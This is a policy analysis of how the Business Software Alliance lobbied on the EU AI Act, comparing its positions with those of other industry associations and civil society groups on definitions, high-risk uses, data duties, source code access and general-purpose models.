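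The rules for AI models took effect on 2 August 2025. The day before, BSA (2025) complained that many companies could not tell whether the rules applied to them until the Commission issued guidelines on 18 July. These companies had lacked legal certainty on the most basic point, and the guidelines gave them only about two weeks' notice. BSA had also argued that companies that only adapt a model, for example to filter emails, should not have the same duties as those that develop a large model for the public.

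The guidelines largely reflect that point. Under their rough test, a company that modifies a model becomes a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing power as training the original did. The employer in the example would almost certainly stay below this threshold. It would then have the duties of a high-risk system provider, but not the separate duties of a general-purpose model provider.

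### Boué's comment in 2024

Boué returned to the subject in November 2024, in an article published by Economist Impact and excerpted on BSA's site (BSA, 2024). He said the Act's approach accounts for risks arising across the AI value chain, meaning all the companies between the first developer and the final user, "rather than regulating the underlying models". He gave the example of a company that licenses a model and refines it with its own data, "which can introduce bias", and said "This is what the act is targeting."

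This is a fair description of the high-risk rules, which apply to systems according to their use. Under Article 25, a company that adapts a licensed system for a high-risk use is responsible for the result. If Boué's company refined a model to rank applicants, it would have to look for the bias it had introduced, but the high-risk rules would not apply if it refined the model to draft advertisements.

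The comment is wrong as a description of the whole Act, because Articles 53 and 55 regulate the underlying models directly, regardless of their later use. The guide *Top 10 Impacts EU AI Act Obligations General Purpose Models* describes this chapter as taking a different regulatory approach from the rest of the Act, which regulates systems. It also quotes recital 97, where lawmakers explained that they kept the notions of models and systems apart "to enable legal certainty".

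The duties for models did not yet apply when Boué spoke, but they had been law since August, and BSA had campaigned over them a year earlier. The passage is short, so he may have been answering a narrower question about the Act's risk categories. His words fit the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had no separate rules for models, much better than the final law. Bias can also enter a model before a customer refines it, and the company that trained the model is part of the value chain.

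### Duties that companies can meet

BSA complained that the proposal might create obligations "impossible to fulfil", which would limit the value of knowing who was responsible for them. It gave two examples. Article 10(3) required datasets to be "free of errors and complete", which large datasets rarely are. Article 14(4) required human oversight that would let people "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of a high-risk system.

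The standard for oversight was also impossible to meet if read literally. The engineers who build a large neural network can't fully explain its behaviour, so a personnel officer who supervises it can't either. The Commission probably did not intend the literal reading, since Article 14(4) applied only "as appropriate to the circumstances". But a company that could be fined for a breach had good reason to worry about it.

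Lawmakers softened both provisions. The adopted Article 10(3) requires data to be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" in view of the system's purpose. Article 14(4) requires that the people overseeing a system be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of it. BSA had asked for wording that focused more on process and outcome, and these changes partly meet that request.

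Flexible duties also make the law less predictable. A company can't tell from the phrase "best extent possible" how much time and money it must spend looking for errors. BSA criticised the proposal for this kind of vagueness elsewhere. It thought the term "state of the art" could cause problems because experts disagree about the best methods and their views change quickly. Flexible duties need either general wording or detailed technical standards, and most of those standards are still missing.

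BSA asked for more precision on risk management because Article 9 of the proposal did not specify which kinds of risk providers had to analyse. It pointed out that these could include financial losses or delays in development, and wanted the article to refer to health, safety and fundamental rights. The adopted Article 9 does so, which was a sensible correction and removed no protection.

BSA also asked for an explicit legal basis for using sensitive personal data to check for bias. To check whether its hiring software ranks people of one ethnic group lower, an employer needs to know the ethnicity of some applicants, but the GDPR restricts the use of such data. Article 10(5) of the proposal already gave providers of high-risk systems limited permission to use it. In 2026 the European Union moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to other AI systems. A company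 may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and must delete it after correcting the bias.

BSA objected more broadly to treating AI like a physical product. It argued that product-safety requirements might fail to protect fundamental rights, because the danger depends on how a customer uses the system. It wanted deployers to do more of the risk management. The adopted Act gives them more duties. Article 26 requires them to assign human oversight and keep logs for at least six months. Article 27 requires some of them, such as public bodies and banks that score borrowers, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using a system. A private employer that ranks applicants does not normally have to make this assessment.

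### Inspections and competing authorities

BSA strongly supported letting most providers assess their own compliance. Self-assessment is cheaper than an outside check, and a company can do it while still designing the system. But it gives the company less certainty about the result, because an authority may later disagree. Self-assessment also makes inspections after sale more important.

BSA opposed any power for authorities to demand source code. It called the proposed powers "rather broad" and said the Commission had not explained how authorities would justify a request or how a company could challenge one. The criticism about justification was only partly right, because Article 64(2) already required a reasoned request and allowed access only where it was necessary to assess compliance. BSA's point about challenging requests was stronger, since source code is often a software company's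 most valuable secret.

Lawmakers kept the power to demand source code but made it a last resort. Under Article 74(13) of the adopted Act, an authority must first exhaust tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation, or find them insufficient. This is better than the ban BSA wanted, because if providers check themselves and authorities can never see the code, they may have no way to settle a serious doubt.

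BSA's other concern was that several authorities might claim the same case, because the Act covers many sectors. It predicted a "first-come-first-judge" system in which authorities would rush to claim powers, sometimes across borders, and it wanted the law to define each body's role. The adopted Act lets a member state appoint several authorities as long as it names a single point of contact. Gstrein and colleagues expected the arrangements to differ widely between countries. They compared them with data protection, where other national authorities have clashed with Ireland's over its handling of large American companies.

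The 2026 amendments made the AI Office, a body within the Commission, the only authority for most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It now also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. It must give the legal basis and purpose for its information requests, and companies can challenge its binding decisions before the EU's Court of Justice. These safeguards give companies under its supervision much of the procedural protection that BSA found missing in 2021.

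Which authority supervises an AI system depends on who built the system and the model it uses. If a company sells an applicant-ranking system based on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office supervises that company, while national authorities supervise the employers who use the system. If an employer adapts another firm's model, a national authority supervises the employer as provider. In both cases a data protection authority can also investigate, because CVs contain personal data. BSA has therefore only partly got the single, clearly competent body it wanted.

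### Time to adapt

BSA asked that companies get a transition period whenever the Commission used its powers to extend the Act to more AI. Without one, a company might have short notice to assess and document a product that the Act did not cover when it went on sale.

Under Article 111(2) of the adopted Act, as amended in 2026, high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. The rules begin to apply to Annex III systems on 2 December 2027. A provider that has sold even one unit by then can keep selling the same type and model, unchanged, without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

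That rule does not guarantee the transition BSA had asked for when the Commission later adds uses to Annex III. Parliament and the Council have three months to object to such an addition, and can extend this by another three, so companies would get some warning. The Commission can also write a longer transition into each measure, but the Act does not require it to.

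## How did BSA's position compare with that of other industry groups?

### Reactions on the day of the proposal

Like BSA, other technology associations issued statements on 21 April 2021 welcoming the risk-based approach. Boué made requests for the negotiations and the period afterwards, but criticised nothing in the text. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) was almost as positive. Christian Borggreen, the head of its Brussels office, hoped that lawmakers would clarify the proposal to avoid "unnecessary red tape for developers and users", and added that regulation alone would not make the EU a leader in AI.

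DIGITALEUROPE's *New AI rules must be streamlined* (2021) contained the sharpest criticism. DIGITALEUROPE represents large technology companies and national trade associations, and its director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, sat on the High-Level Expert Group on AI. She called the proposal "a good baseline" but thought that compliance rules designed for physical products could overburden software firms, many of them small. She was unsure whether founders in high-risk fields would still launch their companies in Europe. She also feared that the 27 member states would each apply the law differently, as she thought had happened with the GDPR.

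The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small firms, was more relaxed that day. In its paper *Artificial Intelligence Act*, it praised the proposal's balance and its regulatory sandboxes, which are schemes for testing a product under an authority's supervision before it goes on sale.

Boué was the only one of the four to ask the EU to work with international partners, which suits an association based in Washington. He and Bonefeld-Dahl held similar views on industry's role. He wanted broad involvement in drafting and applying the law, and she wanted companies to sit on the planned European AI Board on an equal footing with public bodies. In August BSA similarly asked for an expert group that included industry to have a seat on the board.

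### The position papers

BSA's August paper is easier to compare with the papers other associations published over the next three months. Bitkom (2021), the German digital industry association, issued its principles on 4 August. On 6 August, DIGITALEUROPE (2021) published what it called initial findings. The same day, seven national AI associations, including Germany's and France's, published the European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission's regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021).

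DOT Europe (2021), whose members are internet companies such as Google, Amazon and Airbnb, announced its paper in September. BusinessEurope, the employers' confederation, set out its views in *The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)* (2021) at the end of October. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small firms, had become more worried by the time it wrote *European AI Act*. Ten more organisations, including CCIA and several associations of delivery and ride-hailing platforms, signed the *Joint Letter on the European Commission's Proposal for an AI Act* (2021) on 4 October, but BSA did not.

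| Issue | BSA | DIGITALEUROPE | October letter | Other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Refine it to cover only software that is "genuinely AI" | Too wide; cover only techniques that may pose a high risk | Extremely broad; separate AI from traditional software | Bitkom: delete two terms. DOT Europe: exclude purely statistical systems. BusinessEurope: use the expert group's definition |
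| Annex III | Review the list and narrow the employment entry | Keep the list but make it more concrete | Reconsider task allocation | Bitkom: require both a risky sector and a risky use |
| Responsibility | Whoever puts general-purpose AI to a high-risk use becomes the provider | Let companies divide duties by contract | Clarify roles, especially for general-purpose tools | BusinessEurope: give duties to those able to comply |
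| Data quality | Focus on process and outcome | Demands "almost impossible" to meet | Require "best efforts" | European AI Forum: unrealistic |
| Source code | Give authorities no access | Access only as a last resort | Treat it as a trade secret | Bitkom and European AI Forum did not raise it |
| Small firms | Avoid certificates that differ by country | Simpler rules, support and better sandboxes | Clearer definitions and uniform sandboxes | European DIGITAL SME Alliance: financial help with assessments |

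### Different remedies for the same complaint

All these groups thought the definition of AI covered too much software. BSA's criticism was the mildest. It asked lawmakers to refine the definition, while DIGITALEUROPE called it "too wide". The groups differed more importantly in what they wanted instead.

Bitkom wanted to delete "inference and deductive engines" and "statistical approaches" from Annex I of the proposal. This would have removed less than it seems to, because expert systems and optimisation methods would have stayed on the list. A program that plans delivery routes, for example, could still have counted as AI.

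DOT Europe's exclusion would have covered that program if it used only linear programming, a standard method for finding the best plan within fixed limits, such as the cheapest schedule for ten vans. The term "purely statistical" is harder to apply, because linear regression appears in textbooks on both statistics and machine learning.

BusinessEurope preferred the High-Level Expert Group's definition, which centres on systems that display intelligent behaviour and act with some degree of autonomy. "Intelligent" is no easier to test than BSA's "genuinely". Autonomy is a more useful criterion and appears in the adopted definition, although lawmakers took that wording from the OECD.

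DIGITALEUROPE suggested that the definition cover only techniques that might pose a high risk, for example because they keep changing as they learn. This would have made the law harder to use, because companies would have had to judge the risk of their techniques before knowing whether the law applied.

Small Business Standards, which represents small firms in standard-setting, objected that companies had used some of the listed methods for decades without specific regulation. It gave the example of insurers and credit rating organisations that rate customers with statistical models. However, long use does not show that a method treats customers fairly.

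The European AI Forum came closest to dealing with that problem. It wanted the definition to cover only "real AI applications", but it also wanted the Act's bans and duties to apply to other techniques with an equivalent effect, warning that companies could otherwise avoid the rules by building the same product without AI. The second request would have undone much of the first. For example, a lender's hand-written points table would have fallen outside the definition but still been subject to the rules, because it does the same job as a neural network.

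### Annex III and the choice of examples

DIGITALEUROPE was more positive about Annex III than BSA. It supported a detailed list because a list gives companies legal certainty, but it asked for entries with clearer limits. For example, it feared the entry on critical infrastructure might include AI-supported office management software. That seems unlikely, because the entry covered only safety components used in running road traffic and supplying water, gas, heating and electricity.

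Two other associations were still making arguments that BSA had made in December 2020 but did not repeat in August. Bitkom asked lawmakers to restore the White Paper's double test of sector and use. It also wanted the Act to define "significant risks", which would have filled a gap in BSA's earlier version. BusinessEurope wanted the Act to regulate high-risk AI only where existing law had a clear, demonstrated gap. BSA did not explain why it dropped these arguments, though it may have decided that the Commission had settled both questions.

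BSA and the signatories of the October letter both objected to the words "task allocation" in the employment entry. BSA gave the example of routing phone calls. The signatories wrote about digital marketplaces, which use algorithms to match workers with jobs as orders come in. They thought the Commission should weigh the benefits of "restricting this use case" against the drawbacks of restricting access to flexible work.

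Each example probably came from the members' business. BSA members Twilio and Salesforce sell call-centre software. Delivery Platforms Europe and Move EU, which represents ride-hailing companies, signed the letter.

The platform example is the weaker of the two arguments for removing the entry. The signatories described the work these systems allocate as "vital earnings opportunities", and systems that control access to vital earnings are the kind the Commission had in mind. A high-risk label also would not have banned these systems or limited anyone's working hours. Under the adopted wording, an app that offers each delivery to the nearest free courier would probably not be high-risk, but one that favours couriers with high ratings would be.

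### Data and source code

BSA, DIGITALEUROPE, the European AI Forum and the October signatories all objected to the requirement for error-free and complete data. DIGITALEUROPE had the best argument, which was that developers sometimes need to train a system on faulty or incomplete data so that it can cope with real conditions. A speech recogniser trained only on clean studio recordings, for instance, may fail in a noisy car. On this view, literal compliance could make a product worse, which is a more serious objection than BSA's point that compliance was impossible.

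The European AI Forum added that even a representative dataset can mislead, and that developers need some kinds of bias for technical reasons. The forum wanted public bodies to make more of their data available, subject to data protection law. BSA made no similar request in its August paper.

BSA opposed access to source code more firmly than DIGITALEUROPE did. DIGITALEUROPE accepted that authorities might need access as an "absolute last-case resort", and cited the EU's trade agreements with Japan and the United Kingdom, which contain articles on source code. The October signatories said they "strongly disagree" with the requirement as drafted and wanted trade secrets law to protect the code. The adopted Act keeps access as a last resort, which is closest to DIGITALEUROPE's position.

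### General-purpose AI and small firms

BSA went further than DIGITALEUROPE on general-purpose AI. DIGITALEUROPE argued that a provider can't foresee every use of its system and that Article 28 did not do enough to move responsibility to users. It proposed letting companies divide the duties by contract, while BSA wanted the law itself to assign the provider's duties to the customer.

The October signatories illustrated the same problem with an openly available deepfake detector that a police force later uses. They wanted lawmakers to clarify the roles and adjust the requirements but did not ask for a specific exemption.

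BSA said much less about cost. In its August paper, it mentioned small firms once, when it warned that certificates valid in only one country could become trade barriers, and it did not mention sandboxes. DIGITALEUROPE expected "extremely high" compliance costs that would recur with every substantial change to a system, though it gave no figures. It also pointed out that national authorities were allowed but not required to set up sandboxes, so none might be ready when the rules began to apply. BusinessEurope wanted sandboxes to be compulsory. The adopted Act requires every member state to set up at least one or take part in a joint one.

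The European AI Forum proposed letting start-ups run their own sandboxes under a code of conduct, without having to involve an authority, and comply in full only once their product had found a market. That would have removed the supervision that justifies a sandbox. For example, a start-up could have tested recruitment software on real applicants with nobody checking the results.

Membership may explain some of these differences, though this is an inference. BSA's members were mostly established companies that sold software to other organisations. They could afford lawyers, and the question of who counted as the provider affected much of what they sold. DIGITALEUROPE also represented national associations with many smaller members, and its corporate members included likely buyers of AI, such as HSBC and Airbus. An association with both sellers and buyers has good reason to leave the division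 of duties to contracts. But membership is at most a partial explanation, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft belonged to DIGITALEUROPE too and would have gained from BSA's proposal. DIGITALEUROPE had also promised a more detailed paper, so its silence on general-purpose AI in August 2021 is weak evidence of its position.

Small firms later openly opposed BSA's position. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which says its network includes 45,000 companies, accused Big Tech of wanting to exclude general-purpose AI from the Act in its paper *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*. The alliance's members often build products on a large company's model, which they access over the internet through an API. If such a product is high-risk and the Act's duties fall only on the small firm, that firm has to document training data it has never seen and vouch for a development process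 it had no part in. The alliance concluded that providers of cutting-edge models should make them conform to the Act as far as possible before selling them.

BSA argued that a developer does not know what the customer will do with a system, while the alliance argued that customers lack information about how it was developed. Both are correct, and the alliance's point is a strong reason to reject a rule that leaves the developer with no duties.

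The alliance's first position paper had raised the opposite concern, asking whether someone who releases an algorithm for everyone to use would be held responsible for it. The two concerns are compatible if the law treats free tools differently from models that large companies sell, as the adopted Act partly does through its exemptions for open-source models.

*Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, is harsher about motives. It says Big Tech tried to "evade responsibility" by passing compliance on to "downstream deployers". BSA's requests would have moved duties toward deployers, and its members stood to benefit. But it is true that a model developer can't assess an unknown use, whatever the motive for saying so.

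### Why agreement between associations proves little

Nearly all of these papers, available by late 2021, made the same complaints about the definition, the data requirements and the division of duties. This agreement is good evidence of what the industry wanted, but weaker evidence that the complaints were right, because the associations were not independent of each other.

Autodesk, Dropbox, Intel, Microsoft, Oracle, Workday and Zoom belonged to both BSA and DIGITALEUROPE. Microsoft was also a member of DOT Europe, so it could raise concerns with lawmakers through three associations as well as directly. Bitkom and AFNUM, the French digital industry alliance, were national members of DIGITALEUROPE. AFNUM also signed the October letter.

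In August BSA wrote that the definition of "safety component" "remains a source of uncertainty for the qualification of high-risk AI systems". The October signatories described the definition in the same words and, like BSA, proposed that the term follow existing product law. One text may have drawn on the other, or both on an earlier draft, but in either case the repeated sentence adds no new analysis.

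The European AI Forum also found the data requirement unrealistic, although it shared no listed members with BSA and wanted stricter rules on some points. Their agreement carries more weight because the two groups had different interests. The complaint can also be checked regardless of who makes it, since anyone who has worked with a large dataset can confirm that it contains errors.

### The wider range of opinion

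*AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) compares business with other respondents to the Commission's 2020 consultation. It covers 505 responses, 201 of them from companies and business associations. Respondents rated the importance of six kinds of mandatory requirement, including data quality and human oversight, from 1 to 5. Businesses gave an average rating of 4.18, and non-governmental organisations 4.72. Technology businesses averaged 4.06 and other businesses 4.22, a difference that could be due to chance.

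Business was therefore less keen on strict rules than campaigners were, but still rated them as important. These scores don't measure how much the two sides disagreed about the draft, because the questions covered general subjects rather than the draft's wording. A company could have given human oversight a 5 in 2020 and still objected, as BSA did, to a rule that people must "fully understand" the system they oversee.

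The disagreement is much plainer in *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights*, a statement that 114 civil society organisations published on 30 November 2021 (European Digital Rights, Access Now, Panoptykon Foundation et al., 2021). It called the proposal's risk-based approach "dysfunctional" and objected that the law sorted systems into categories in advance, although the risk also depends on where and how people use them.

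BSA had started from the same premise but wanted fewer uses on the Annex III list and no provider duties for developers of general-purpose AI. The civil society groups wanted to add healthcare and insurance to the list and let the Commission add further areas later. They also wanted deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using any high-risk system and to register each use in a public database. These duties would have been in addition to the provider's. BSA also favoured more duties for deployers, so the two sides were closer on that point than their language suggests.

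They were furthest apart on openness. BSA did not want even the authorities to see source code, while European Digital Rights and colleagues wanted providers to publish the general logic and main design choices of every high-risk system. Providers would not have had to publish the code, but they would have had to give competitors and the public much more information than BSA was willing to give a regulator.

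Industry groups sometimes agreed with the campaigners. The European AI Forum also wanted a wider ban on biometric identification in public places, covering use after the event as well as in real time, with no exceptions for particular crimes. The small firms' alliance shared the campaigners' concern that large companies dominate the bodies that write technical standards.

### The joint paper of February 2023

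By early 2023 Parliament was working on its own version of the Act, and many associations had begun to defend the Commission's. On 23 February BSA and thirteen other groups said in a joint statement that they were worried Parliament might be "significantly deviating" from the original proposal. The signatories included BusinessEurope, AFNUM and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), as well as associations of carmakers, insurers, medical technology companies and makers of garden machinery.

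BSA and BusinessEurope had asked for changes to that proposal in 2021, and AFNUM and ITI had signed the October letter. In the same statement, the fourteen still asked for a definition of AI in line with the OECD's work, an Annex III limited to uses that are "truly high-risk" and the freedom to allocate responsibilities by contract. They wanted to keep the Commission's basic design but narrow what it covered. The Commission's text was also a better starting point for them than the alternatives because it had no separate rules for general-purpose AI, which the Council had already voted to add.

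A coalition this broad could agree only on general principles. The fourteen groups asked lawmakers to allocate responsibilities "properly" but did not say how, and a carmaker that buys AI might disagree about that with the company that sells it. They did not mention source code, sandboxes or general-purpose AI. They applauded the "constructive spirit" of the negotiations in Parliament and urged it to take more time. Parliament adopted its position in June.
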